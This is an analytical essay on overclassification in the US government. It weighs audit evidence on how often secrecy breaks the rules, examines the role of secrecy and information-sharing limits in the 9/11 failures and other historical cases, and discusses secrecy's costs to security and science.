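An inspector general who finds 10 percent and an official who guesses 50 percent could both be right, because they may define overclassification differently. The inspectors used ISOO's definition, which counts a document as overclassified if it fails one of the conditions for classification or is classified at too high a level. This definition covers only violations of the rules, so it would not count the radar memo's pages about rain.

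The damage standard is also easy to meet. At the Environmental Protection Agency, the inspector general questioned parts of a classified scientific report. The report included doubts about whether releasing some of its data would threaten national security, and under the rules, officials in significant doubt should not classify. The agency's security office then explained the threat, and the inspector general accepted the explanation. The office may well have been right, but an inspector with no independent knowledge of the threat can't easily reject an explanation from specialists.

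Audits also miss some overclassification in derivative documents, which are classified because they reuse information that is already classified. Inspectors commonly check these documents against their source or a classification guide, so an accurately marked document passes even if the original decision was needless or the guide is too broad. Since nearly all classification is derivative, a rule-based audit mostly measures how accurately people apply earlier decisions and guides.

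In 2013, six of the 13 inspectors did not address overclassification, five found some and two found none. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* called the Defense Department review superficial because it treated classification mainly as a matter of procedure. This criticism seems fair, although the inspectors had few alternatives because Congress had ordered them to evaluate compliance with the rules.

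GAO's auditors came from outside the executive branch and were more willing to question classification decisions. In their 2006 study, they read 111 recent documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense and questioned the classification of 29 (26 percent). In 16 instances they doubted that everything marked secret met the criteria. In 10 the writer had treated similar information differently within the same document, and in 5 the stated reason for classification did not seem to match the contents. GAO acknowledged that the sample was not random, so the 26 percent describes only those 111 documents.

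### The 2006 audit of withdrawn records

In December 2005 a researcher, Matthew Aid, complained to the National Archives that historical records had disappeared from its open shelves. His complaint led to the largest review of whether documents should be secret, ISOO's *Withdrawal of Records from Public Access at the National Archives* (2006). The auditors found that since 1999 agencies and archivists had made ten separate efforts to search public records for information they thought should still be secret, and had removed at least 25,315 records.

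The auditors examined 1,353 of these. They called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the information in the record clearly still met the standard for classification, and inappropriate if clearly none did or if the agency had broken the rules for reclassifying released information. They called doubtful cases "questionable". Overall they judged 64 percent appropriate, 24 percent inappropriate and 12 percent questionable, but the results varied a great deal between efforts.

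| Who withdrew the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after documents appeared online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

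The 24 percent figure is a poor summary of the table, though people often cite it as the share of needless secrets. The emergency management agency's 134 records all count as inappropriate because the rules at the time forbade reclassifying anything an agency had properly released. The auditors said this applied even to records whose contents met the standard for secrecy. Without those records, the inappropriate share falls to about 15 percent.

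The overall figure also gives the Air Force too little weight, because the Air Force withdrew 80 percent of the records in these five groups but its records made up only 30 percent of the sample. Weighting each group by the number of records withdrawn gives about 12 percent inappropriate withdrawals, 17 percent questionable and 71 percent appropriate.

On the other hand, the auditors' test for an appropriate withdrawal was generous to the agencies, since a single sensitive fact was enough to justify removing a whole record. Many records in the two CIA groups passed only because a CIA official was named on the distribution list. This was true of about 45 percent of the records that passed in the group that the CIA pulled after documents appeared online. Nearly all of those contained one of the same two names, and the CIA had already declassified one of the names. An archivist could have blacked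 out the name and kept the rest of the record available to the public.

The CIA's search of the State Department files went further. After looking closely at the first batch they had pulled, its reviewers proposed to keep fewer than 1 percent of the records entirely secret, release parts of 68 percent, and release 32 percent in full. The agency then withheld the whole batch, along with about as many unclassified records, to disguise which ones it was worried about. That may have been a sensible way to hide something that had already been in public view, but it kept many harmless records from researchers.

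The auditors also found that agencies generally asked whether they could keep a record secret and seldom whether they should. Some of the withdrawn information was still available in published government histories, and withdrawing a record could draw attention to it. The 24 percent excludes records that met the standard but were not worth withdrawing, which the auditors did not count.

The sample has problems too. The auditors hoped to sample 42 boxes of the State Department files but could access only 27. When an Air Force box was missing, they took the next relevant one on the shelf. The Air Force had also loosened its declassification guide several times during its search, so some withdrawals that looked wrong in 2006 had followed the guide in force when reviewers made them.

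Even a perfect sample of these records would not represent secrets in general. Nearly all of them were more than 25 years old, and information that old has to meet a stricter test to stay secret, which should raise the failure rate. But agencies had picked most of them out of a much larger collection because they looked dangerous, which should lower it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Do reviewers agree about the same document?

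All of these rates rely on a competent reviewer being able to tell whether a document needs to be secret. If reviewers often disagree, a measured rate depends partly on who did the reviewing. The obvious test would be to have several reviewers judge the same documents independently and count how often they agree. Nobody seems to have published such a test on classified documents, so the evidence is indirect.

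The Kennedy Library's records come closest to showing how much is withheld without need. In 2002 a team of experienced reviewers from the National Archives picked out 405 records that might contain information the library had no authority to declassify. By the time of the ISOO audit, the agencies with a stake in the information had decided on 399 and found that 319, or 80 percent, could be made public in full. In a second search, library staff sent agencies 612 records. The agencies had decided on 269 and cleared 156 of those, or 58 percent.

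Yet when ISOO's auditors sampled the library's withdrawals, they judged 98 percent appropriate. The comparison is inexact because the library had left about half of the first 405 on the shelves and probably withdrew the more sensitive half. The auditors may also have mainly checked whether staff were right to refer a record to its owners, and an agency can choose to release information that it could legally withhold. Still, the gap is so wide that reviewers probably applied different standards to similar papers.

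GAO got a more direct comparison by asking the Defense offices to respond to its doubts. Three offices replied, covering 17 of the 29 documents. In 13 of those, GAO had questioned whether all the marked information needed to be secret. The offices agreed that the information was unclassified in five documents and should drop from Secret to Confidential in a sixth. They gave no opinion on three and apparently stood by their decisions on the other four, so they conceded six of the ten cases on which they took a position. GAO had already picked out these cases as doubtful, so it and the offices probably agree more often on ordinary documents.

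The Defense inspector general surveyed 129 people who do derivative classification, and 60 percent had come across similar information in documents classified at different levels. Many of these differences presumably reflect judgment or habit, because the writers had the same executive order to follow and often the same guides. Others could have arisen because the details differed or one document was older.

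Given this kind of disagreement among reviewers, a difference between, say, 7 percent at one department and 10 percent at another is probably not worth interpreting. The disagreement does not mean that the true rate of needless secrecy is high, because reviewers can err in both directions.

### A plausible range

Inspectors general put the share of recent documents that break the rules at about 3 to 10 percent, and GAO's auditors questioned 26 percent of the documents in their sample. A reasonable range is perhaps 5 to 25 percent. The lower half has better support, because the Defense offices defended some of the documents GAO questioned, and GAO did not choose its sample at random.

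About 12 percent of the old records that agencies took back from the open shelves clearly should have stayed there, or nearly 30 percent if we count all the questionable ones. Withholding more of a document than necessary is probably much more common than either figure suggests. The appeals panel opens at least part of most documents it decides on, and the CIA withdrew whole records to protect one name.

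We still don't know how many secrets meet the damage standard but do more harm than good. No one has produced a count that supports either Haave's 50 percent or McDaniel's 90 percent. Haave's figure could be right if it covers secrets of this kind, and no audit rules out McDaniel's, because no auditor has tried to weigh the benefits of release.

Estimates of how often classification decisions break the rules start at 5 percent. If that rate held for the 49 million derivative decisions in 2017, officials needlessly classified or overmarked something about 2.5 million times that year.

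## What has excessive secrecy cost security, and what has secrecy protected?

Most needless secrets probably harm nobody, so even an accurate count of them would not show how much harm they do. People who argue that secrecy has led to deaths usually cite the attacks of September 11, 2001. The CIA had known for twenty months that a suspected terrorist held an American visa, but the FBI began looking for him only about two weeks before he helped hijack a plane. The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress set up in 2002, worked out who had known what and where the information stopped being passed on.

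Overclassification is only one reason information can fail to reach the right person. A cleared person may not receive a correctly classified secret because nobody has decided that they need to know it. Before 2001, legal rules nicknamed "the wall" also limited what intelligence officials gave to criminal investigators. Sometimes people who were free to share information didn't see that it mattered.

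### The two men in Kuala Lumpur

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned of travel plans by men called Nawaf, Khalid and Salem, whom officials suspected of belonging to a terrorist "operational cadre". The NSA already had enough in its database to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al Hazmi. But it saw its job as supporting agencies such as the CIA, so it "waited to be asked", as the 9/11 Commission put it, and nobody asked. Secrecy played no part in this failure, since the NSA's own analysts could have searched the database.

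The CIA identified Khalid al Mihdhar, tracked him to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, and learned that he had a U.S. visa. On January 5 an FBI officer on loan to the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI, but nobody sent it. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) says the draft was apparently in the wrong format or needed editing. CBS News reported instead that the officer needed a CIA supervisor's approval and never got it.

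Justice Department investigators found the draft only in February 2004, when they noticed its title in a list of CIA documents. They describe the discovery in *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of their report on the FBI. Everyone involved said they did not remember the draft. A CIA officer had told colleagues on January 5 that the information had gone to the FBI, but the CIA's investigators could not establish whether it had.

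Hazmi and Mihdhar flew on to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them, and landed in Los Angeles on January 15. In March CIA headquarters received a cable with the news that Hazmi had been on the Los Angeles flight. Nobody told the FBI or asked the State Department to put either man on its watchlist of suspected terrorists. The two men moved to San Diego, where they lodged with a long-time FBI informant.

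Classification is hard to blame for any of this. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that 50 to 60 people, including officers on loan from the FBI, read at least one of six cables about the men's travel, and all of them were allowed to see the information. The investigators blamed overwork, confusion about responsibilities and bad management, and found that the CIA had "no coherent, functioning watchlisting program". One FBI supervisor posted to the CIA's bin Laden unit told the Justice Department that he had tried to read every incoming cable but could not keep up, and his successor did not think reading them all was his job.

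### What the Cole investigators were not told

In October 2000 al Qaeda bombed an American destroyer, the USS Cole, in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. FBI agents learned that a man known as Khallad had helped direct the attack. In January 2001 a joint FBI-CIA source said he was 90 percent certain that a photograph from the Kuala Lumpur meeting showed Khallad. Mihdhar had therefore met one of the men behind the bombing, but the CIA did not tell the FBI's Cole investigators.

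An FBI agent had been working with the source but didn't speak his language, and the CIA officer who did usually didn't translate. The identification appeared only in the CIA's internal operational reports, which the agent was not allowed to read. Those reports probably deserved to be secret, because they concerned a live source. The problem was that a need-to-know limit kept them from an agent who was working with that source. Misjudgment may also have contributed, since the 9/11 Commission thought the CIA officer might not have understood what the identification meant.

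In May 2001 a CIA official whom the Commission calls "John" reread the old cables and saw both the visa and the flight to Los Angeles. He concluded that "something bad was definitely up". But he was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia and never told his FBI counterpart that the men might be in the United States. He was on loan to the FBI at the time, so this was simply a misjudgment.

On June 11 an FBI analyst, "Jane", went to New York and showed the Cole agents three surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why the pictures had been taken and where the rest were. Jane had found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East that the agents would have recognized from an earlier case. But the reports carried an NSA warning against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office, so she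 did not mention them.

A CIA analyst at the meeting, "Dave", knew about the visa, the flight and Khallad. He did not volunteer this information, and later said he was not authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he had known anything. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar, who had left the country the year before, received a new American visa. He flew to New York on July 4.

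The NSA's warning was a result of "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations. A 1978 law let the government get special warrants to gather foreign intelligence. Justice Department lawyers worried that a judge might think prosecutors were using these warrants to avoid the stricter rules for criminal cases. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for passing intelligence from the FBI to prosecutors. The procedures did not restrict sharing between FBI agents, but many at the FBI came to believe, wrongly, that they could not share any intelligence with colleagues on criminal cases.

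Neither the wall nor Dave's silence was an example of overclassification. Lowering the reports from Top Secret to Secret would not have helped the agents, because the warning applied to criminal investigators regardless of their clearance.

### The search in August

That summer John asked "Mary", an FBI analyst at the CIA, to go through the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. On August 21 she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and understood it at once. The next day, immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Both men went on the watchlist on August 24. On August 28 Jane asked the FBI's New York office to look for Mihdhar, in a request marked "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

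One of the Cole agents wanted to join the search. Jane told him that the wall kept him out because he was a criminal investigator, and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. He wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the Cole case, and the NSA had already approved sharing its information with him.

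Instead, the search went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York databases and the hotel on Mihdhar's entry form, and on September 11 he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

The 9/11 Commission thought a larger search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, though investigators would also have needed luck. The government could then have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case. But the Commission doubted that watchlisting alone would have prevented the attacks, because neither man was a pilot and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country.

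### The arrest of Moussaoui

In August 2001 a flight instructor in Minnesota became suspicious of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747 although he could barely fly. Immigration officers arrested him on August 16 for overstaying his visa. FBI agents in Minneapolis suspected he was planning a hijacking and wanted to search his laptop, but they doubted they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant. For an intelligence warrant, they had to show that he was working for a foreign power. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but the FBI's lawyers decided this was not enough.

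This was mostly a dispute about law and evidence. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* examined the FBI's caution about intelligence warrants, the conflict between Minneapolis and headquarters, and the poor circulation of threat information. An FBI agent in Phoenix had warned headquarters in July that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, but no manager there saw his memo until after the attacks.

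The agencies did share some of the information about Moussaoui. On August 23 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw no link to al Qaeda, regarded the case as the FBI's, and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House.

FBI headquarters also forbade Minneapolis to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) its full report. Headquarters instead sent a summary that left out the agent's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane. A supervisor in Minneapolis got around this by sending the agent to the local FAA office, but the 9/11 Commission found no sign that the FAA did anything.

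Publicizing Moussaoui's arrest might have prevented the September 11 attacks. According to the 9/11 Commission, Ramzi Binalshibh, who helped coordinate the plot and had sent Moussaoui money, said its leaders might have canceled the attacks if they had known of the arrest. This is better evidence for openness than the case of Hazmi and Mihdhar, but it is still a plotter's guess after the event. Officials could probably have announced an immigration arrest without declassifying anything, so classification may not have been the problem here either.

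### How much of the failure was due to classification?

The 9/11 Commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot. Limits on who could see information, including the misread wall, seem to have contributed to four: the identification of Khallad, the New York meeting, the August search and the Moussaoui case. In the other six, people who already had the information failed to act on it or connect it with other information. The Commission did not blame any of the ten on a document that was classified too highly or should have been public.

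The official inquiries disagreed about how much the habit of secrecy mattered. In 2002 a joint congressional inquiry argued that the CIA's efforts to protect its sources had made the agency reluctant to share information. The CIA Office of Inspector General blamed badly run arrangements for sharing, replying that the failures "do not lie in reluctance to share." The office also recommended that an outside board review the performance of Tenet and other senior officials, so it doesn't seem to have been protecting anyone.

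The 9/11 Commission was much harder on secrecy in its recommendations. In the chapter *How to Do It?*, it wrote that security requirements "nurture overclassification and excessive compartmentation" and that nobody has to bear the long-term consequences. It objected that need-to-know assumes both that officials can tell in advance who will use a piece of information and that the risk of disclosure outweighs the benefit of sharing. It wanted agencies to replace their "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one.

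In outline, the proposal was that an agency would first write each report in its most shareable form, leaving out how it got the information. Officials at other agencies could find that version by searching a common network and could ask for more detail, and the network would record who had looked at what. This would have addressed a problem in the Mihdhar case. When Jane searched an intelligence database before the New York meeting, she found the NSA reports but nothing about Mihdhar's visa, because the CIA had not circulated its reports on tracking him.

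The Commission's account supports its complaint about compartments fairly well but provides very little evidence about overclassification. The best case for blaming classification is that it kept warnings from the public. In December 1999, a customs inspector caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. The news was full of his arrest, and worried citizens swamped FBI offices with calls. In the summer of 2001, the government had many alarming reports but kept nearly all of them secret.

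Publishing those reports might have made airlines and flight schools more alert. But the reports were vague and mostly about attacks overseas, so it is hard to know what people would have done differently. Even the Ressam case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the inspector who stopped him credited her training and experience, and the government's heightened alert appears to have played no part.

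Restrictions on sharing therefore deserve a modest part of the blame for the failure. There is little documented evidence that overclassification, in either sense, contributed to it. Overclassification may have contributed indirectly by getting officials used to withholding information, but nobody has measured that effect.

### Truman and VENONA

Need-to-know rules can also keep information from the people in charge. In 1943 the US Army began trying to decrypt telegrams between Moscow and Soviet offices abroad, in a project later named VENONA. Its codebreakers had their first important successes in 1946. Their work helped expose the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, and the spy Julius Rosenberg.

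Senator Moynihan concluded that nobody had told President Harry Truman. He relied on an October 1949 FBI memo about an argument among senior officers. Admiral Earl Stone, who ran the military's codebreaking agency, wanted the president and the head of the CIA informed, but General Carter Clarke of the Army objected strongly. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke and said he would take personal responsibility for telling the president if the contents warranted it.

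Historians disagree about what Truman knew of VENONA. Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, who edited a volume of VENONA documents for the government in 1996, found no definitive evidence that anyone had briefed him. They thought he either did not know of the project or did not grasp its importance, because he publicly dismissed several espionage charges that the telegrams supported. Jerrold and Leona Schecter argued in a 2002 book that he had been told, though they relied on recollections from decades later. The FBI sent the White House reports about suspected spies, so Truman may have heard the accusations without learning how strong the evidence was.

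William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked among the codebreakers, had told Moscow about the project by about 1948. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was also a Soviet agent, learned of it the following year. If Moynihan was right, Stalin's government knew more about the project than the American president did.

American officials had good reason to hide the Venona project at first, because they did not yet know that Weisband had betrayed it. Keeping it from the president, and from the public until 1995, is much harder to defend. Moynihan thought earlier release would have settled arguments about Soviet spying that divided Americans for decades. That is plausible, although many people would probably have doubted decrypted telegrams they could not check.

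### Shutting out allies and police, and wearing down respect

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress barred the US government from sharing nuclear weapons data with any other country. Britain had to work out much of the design again and tested its own bomb in 1952. The two governments resumed close nuclear cooperation only in 1958. Yet the worry about leaks was reasonable, because Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, had become a leading scientist in Britain's program. His arrest in 1950 helped to end talks about sharing.

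Secrecy also kept information from people responsible for safety at home. According to the 9/11 Commission, local police departments and airport managers received terrorism intelligence around the turn of the millennium of a kind they had never seen before and would not see again until the attacks at the earliest. Plans and intelligence about al Qaeda traveled around the Pentagon in a red ziplock package that many generals and admirals were not cleared to open.

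The Pentagon Papers case offers some support for the Moynihan Commission's view that classifying too much makes people take real secrets less seriously. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the papers, a Top Secret history of the Vietnam War. In an affidavit, Max Frankel of the New York Times described how officials and reporters in Washington routinely traded classified information. Justice Potter Stewart warned that when everything is classified, "the cynical or the careless" disregard the system.

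Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. This makes warnings like the one he gave the Court harder to believe. Max Frankel's affidavit in the case shows only that officials ignored classification stamps, perhaps because so many were needless or because leaking was useful to them.

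### The money

The Moynihan Commission reported that protecting classified information cost $5.6 billion in 1995 (about $9 billion in 2017 dollars), split about equally between government agencies and their contractors. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that the agencies alone spent about $18.4 billion in 2017.

That comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because the 1995 figure left out the CIA and agencies have changed what they count. ISOO has also warned that the agencies' recent figures are unreliable, so nobody has a good current total.

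Agencies would still have to spend most of this money if overclassification ended. If an agency released a needless tenth of its secrets, it would still need guards, safes and a secure computer network for the rest, so its security bill would fall by less than a tenth. It would save more if it could close a whole vault or stop requiring clearances for some jobs.

### What secrecy has protected

Some secrets protect people's lives. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling Moscow the names of Soviet officials secretly working for the United States. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that he had compromised more than 100 operations and that at least ten agents had been executed. One was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who had passed secrets to the Americans for about two decades. Ames had been in charge of counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations, so his job required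 him to know much of what he sold. Stricter limits on access might have reduced the damage but could not have prevented it.

Codebreaking depends on secrecy even more directly, because an enemy who learns of it can change the code. In September 1944 General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote to Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, who had learned that the United States had been reading Japanese codes before Pearl Harbor. Marshall urged him not to reveal this, explaining that the Navy had relied on decoded messages at the Battle of Midway and that American forces were still using them to find Japanese ships. Dewey kept the secret throughout the campaign, which he lost.

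Marshall's letter also describes a case of secrecy going wrong. He told Dewey that American intelligence officers had secretly searched the Japanese embassy's offices in Portugal without telling the Army. Japan responded by changing a military code that the Army had been reading, and more than a year later the Army still had not broken the new one. The officers would presumably have stayed away if they had known the Army was reading the code, so sharing too little seems to have made the Army lose the source it was trying to protect.

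In one clear recent case, the government also withheld too little. In March 2006, under pressure from Republicans in Congress, intelligence officials began posting captured Iraqi documents online so the public could help study them. In November, the New York Times reported that some of the documents described Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War, including diagrams and equations for building a bomb. Experts thought these went beyond what was already public. The government took down the site, but it couldn't recall any copies people had already made. No one seems to have shown that anybody used the material.

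We can't tell from these cases how many of the government's secrets are like them. But they make it easier to believe ISOO's auditors, who found that 64 percent of the withdrawn records they sampled in 2006 were properly classified. They also help explain why officials are so afraid of releasing something by mistake, since releasing a single name can lead to an execution.

### Harmless pieces

Officials sometimes withhold harmless-looking facts because an enemy could combine them with others. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. A federal appeals court accepted a version of it in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), reasoning that analysts can piece together "seemingly innocuous information" to show how a hidden operation works.

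Harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined. In late 2017 Strava, which makes an exercise-tracking app, published a map of its users' combined running and cycling routes. One soldier's jog reveals very little, but in January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that the routes together traced the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan.

But officials could use the same argument to withhold almost anything. The legal scholar David Pozen pointed out in 2005 that courts find such claims very hard to test, because the official need not identify the other pieces or the person who would combine them. Suppose the Navy withheld the rainfall table in the radar memo because it could help a hostile crew work out when the radar is blind. The crew could get the same figures from any weather service, so withholding them would gain nothing. A court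 could reasonably ask what a fact would add to the information an enemy can already get.

Combining the pieces is also harder than the argument implies. In April 2001 the CIA began studying someone called "Mukhtar" who seemed to be planning attacks, and in June it received a report that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On August 28 the bin Laden unit received a cable reporting that Mukhtar was Mohammed's nickname. Mohammed was organizing the September 11 attacks, but according to the 9/11 Commission nobody made the connection. Cleared analysts failed with all the pieces in their own files, though an enemy might be luckier or work harder. If scattered facts are dangerous because an enemy could combine them, that is also a reason to let one's own analysts see them together.

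### Did sharing lead to the mass leaks?

After 2001 the government gave many more people access to its secrets, and some of them leaked them. The State Department made its cables available on a military network, partly to improve sharing after September 11. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables and nearly half a million military reports. One of the first cables WikiLeaks published came from the embassy in Iceland, and an analyst in Baghdad had little reason to read it. That November the State Department cut the military network's access to its cable database.

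Three years later Edward Snowden, a contractor who helped run the NSA's computer systems in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of its files. Officials told National Public Radio that many of the files had been on an internal site where analysts could read and discuss them. Wider sharing probably made this easier, but computer systems need administrators under any policy, and they usually have broad access.

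In 2023 investigators traced secret reports on the war in Ukraine to Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, who had posted them in an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's unit had encouraged technicians to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need, and some failed to report everything they knew.

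Wider access clearly contributed to Manning's leak and probably to the other two, though poor supervision may have mattered as much. The 9/11 Commission had called for access controls and a record of every query as well as more sharing, but agencies gave more people access before they could reliably detect bulk copying. Ames also did his damage years before the push for wider sharing.

Some of the leaks did not do the harm that officials predicted. At Manning's sentencing in 2013, the general who had led the military's review testified that he knew of nobody killed because the published documents named them. Snowden's files showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and Congress ended that program in 2015. Much of the evidence about damage to intelligence gathering is classified, and nobody has published a count of the attacks that better sharing prevented, so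 we can't say whether the wider access did more good than harm.

### The records that are still secret

Some of the evidence about September 11 is still classified. The CIA released its inspector general's full 2005 report only a decade later, with significant redactions, after long-standing requests under the Freedom of Information Act (Zenko, *Top Ten Findings of the CIA Inspector General's Report on 9/11*).

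The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000 to advise on declassification, wants two other sets of records opened first. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists a 7,000-word summary of what the president's daily intelligence briefings contained about al Qaeda, bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks, and transcripts of seventeen interviews, including those with the president and vice president. The 9/11 Commission produced both sets and wanted the public to see them. The Board wrote that keeping them secret for more than two decades raised "serious concerns about transparency, accountability, and public trust".

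The Board held a public meeting on the records at the Capitol in January 2026. Members of both houses of Congress have since asked it to review particular documents. The Board expected to send recommendations to the president before the end of the year. Neither set appears to have been released by early December.

Classified government records from 2001 will be automatically declassified after 25 years, on December 31, 2026, unless agencies claim an exemption. Under the same rule, papers the 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 would not be declassified until the end of 2029.

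## What has secrecy cost science?

Secrecy can slow research as well as investigations, and the evidence on research is better because it includes comparison groups. The US government has ordered thousands of inventors to keep their patent applications secret. Economists compared these inventions with similar ones that were public and found that the secret ones were followed by fewer new inventions. Governments have also released scientific work after hiding it for years, which gives a rough idea of how long everyone else had to wait for it.

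Most of this secrecy probably followed the rules, because a new radar or code usually meets the damage standard. Most of the harm to science therefore comes from overclassification in the second sense, where the rules permit secrecy that does more harm than good.

### How secrecy slows research

Suppose the Navy office that wrote the radar memo also has measurements of how heavy rain scatters a radar signal. A university engineer trying to build a better weather radar needs them but doesn't know they exist, so she spends a year repeating them. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter in a guide to classification at the Department of Energy, calls this "needless duplication of effort". It adds that governments keep some information secret partly to make an enemy repeat the work. Duplication does harm only when people on one's own side have to do it.

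Secret work also gets less criticism. Researchers find mistakes partly by publishing results for outsiders to criticize, but a classified report may have only a few readers, none of them expert in the right field. The Energy Department guide gives the example of the British navy, which in 1912 and 1913 secretly chose between rival systems for aiming its ships' guns. Secrecy supposedly helped lead the navy to pick the worse system, which contributed to heavy losses at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Historians have since disputed whether the rejected system was better, which weakens the example.

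An idea from one field often solves a problem in another, and need-to-know rules can prevent that even inside a secret program. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Congress in 1946 that scientists do better work when they know more about related fields. He accepted that his rules had probably made some of them less effective, but thought military security mattered more. His view has some support, since the project built an atomic bomb in about three years under those rules.

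Secrecy may also lead officials to ignore public research. In the spring of 1960 the social scientist Lloyd Free surveyed a thousand Cubans and concluded that they overwhelmingly supported Fidel Castro. American agencies received his report, but a year later the United States backed the Bay of Pigs invasion, which was supposed to set off a revolt against Castro. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention if the survey had been classified. That is a guess, and officials may just have preferred what Cuban exiles were telling them.

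Finally, secrecy may keep able people out of classified research. Scientists earn their peers' respect by publishing, which secret work often prevents. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, reported that fear of being unable to publish was making it harder to hire. But the Energy Department guide bases most of its claims about lost talent and weak criticism on the opinions of experienced people, which can't establish how large the effects are.

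### The lead-time argument

The Wright Commission, the 1957 inquiry that Congress set up, warned that too much secrecy could reduce the head start over rivals that secrecy is supposed to give a country. It wrote that overclassification slows science and so deprives the country of "the lead time that results from the free exchange of ideas".

The argument for secrecy depends on whether it delays rivals more than the country's own researchers. If hiding a discovery delays a rival by three years and the country's own researchers by one, the country gains two years. If a spy or an independent discovery cuts the rival's delay to six months, the country loses six months. Rivals often make the same discovery independently. In the spring of 1939, groups in New York, Paris and the Soviet Union separately measured how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits, and each could conclude that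 a chain reaction was possible.

The Defense Science Board (1970) developed this argument much further. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired its task force on secrecy. Its members included Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and Alexander Flax, who had recently run the office in charge of American spy satellites. They guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and they advised the Pentagon not to count on vital information staying secret for more than one. They pointed out that Britain and China had developed hydrogen bombs without much delay despite elaborate American and Soviet precautions.

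Meanwhile, the task force thought secrecy was holding Americans back. It said the American lead in microwave electronics and computers grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. Work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after the government opened that field in the mid-1950s. Engineers had developed the transistor mostly in the open, and the task force doubted they would have done as well in secret. It also reported that secret laboratories were struggling to recruit the most brilliant scientists, and one member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade. But the task force was writing at the height of protests against the Vietnam War, when many scientists had other reasons to refuse weapons work.

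The Seitz Task Force wanted the Pentagon to leave basic research and most early development open. It would have reserved secrecy mainly for detailed designs and manufacturing techniques, and for things like war plans, intelligence sources and the weaknesses of weapons. Anyone who classified something would have had to justify it in writing and set an end date, normally one to five years away. Officials would also have had to weigh what secrecy denied an enemy against how much openness might speed up American work, a comparison the damage standard still does not require.

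The task force thought these changes could reduce the volume of classified scientific and technical information by "perhaps as much as 90 percent". The figure covers only technical information, and part of the reduction would come from ending secrecy sooner, so it doesn't mean that 90 percent of all secrets were needless. At the time, much technical information marked Top Secret took twelve years to become public. If agencies had released it after three, the stock of such secrets would eventually have fallen by three-quarters, even if officials had kept classifying as much each year. To reach 90 percent, officials would also have had to classify 60 percent less each year.

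Even so, the 90 percent figure was an opinion. The task force said it had the time and staff to examine only a few cases in detail, and its success stories have no comparison group. American electronics might have flourished after 1946 anyway, because the war had trained thousands of engineers and the military kept buying what they made.

### Patents under wartime secrecy

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for some years in exchange for publishing how it works. A secrecy order suspends both the right and the publication. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office impose such orders on inventions whose disclosure might harm public safety or defense. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200, or one for every 25 applications. The inventions included radar, codes and synthetic rubber. Inventors had no right of appeal and could go to prison for disclosing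 their work. Any one of four reviewing agencies could have an order imposed, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office would lift it. In November 1945 the office canceled nearly all the remaining orders at once.

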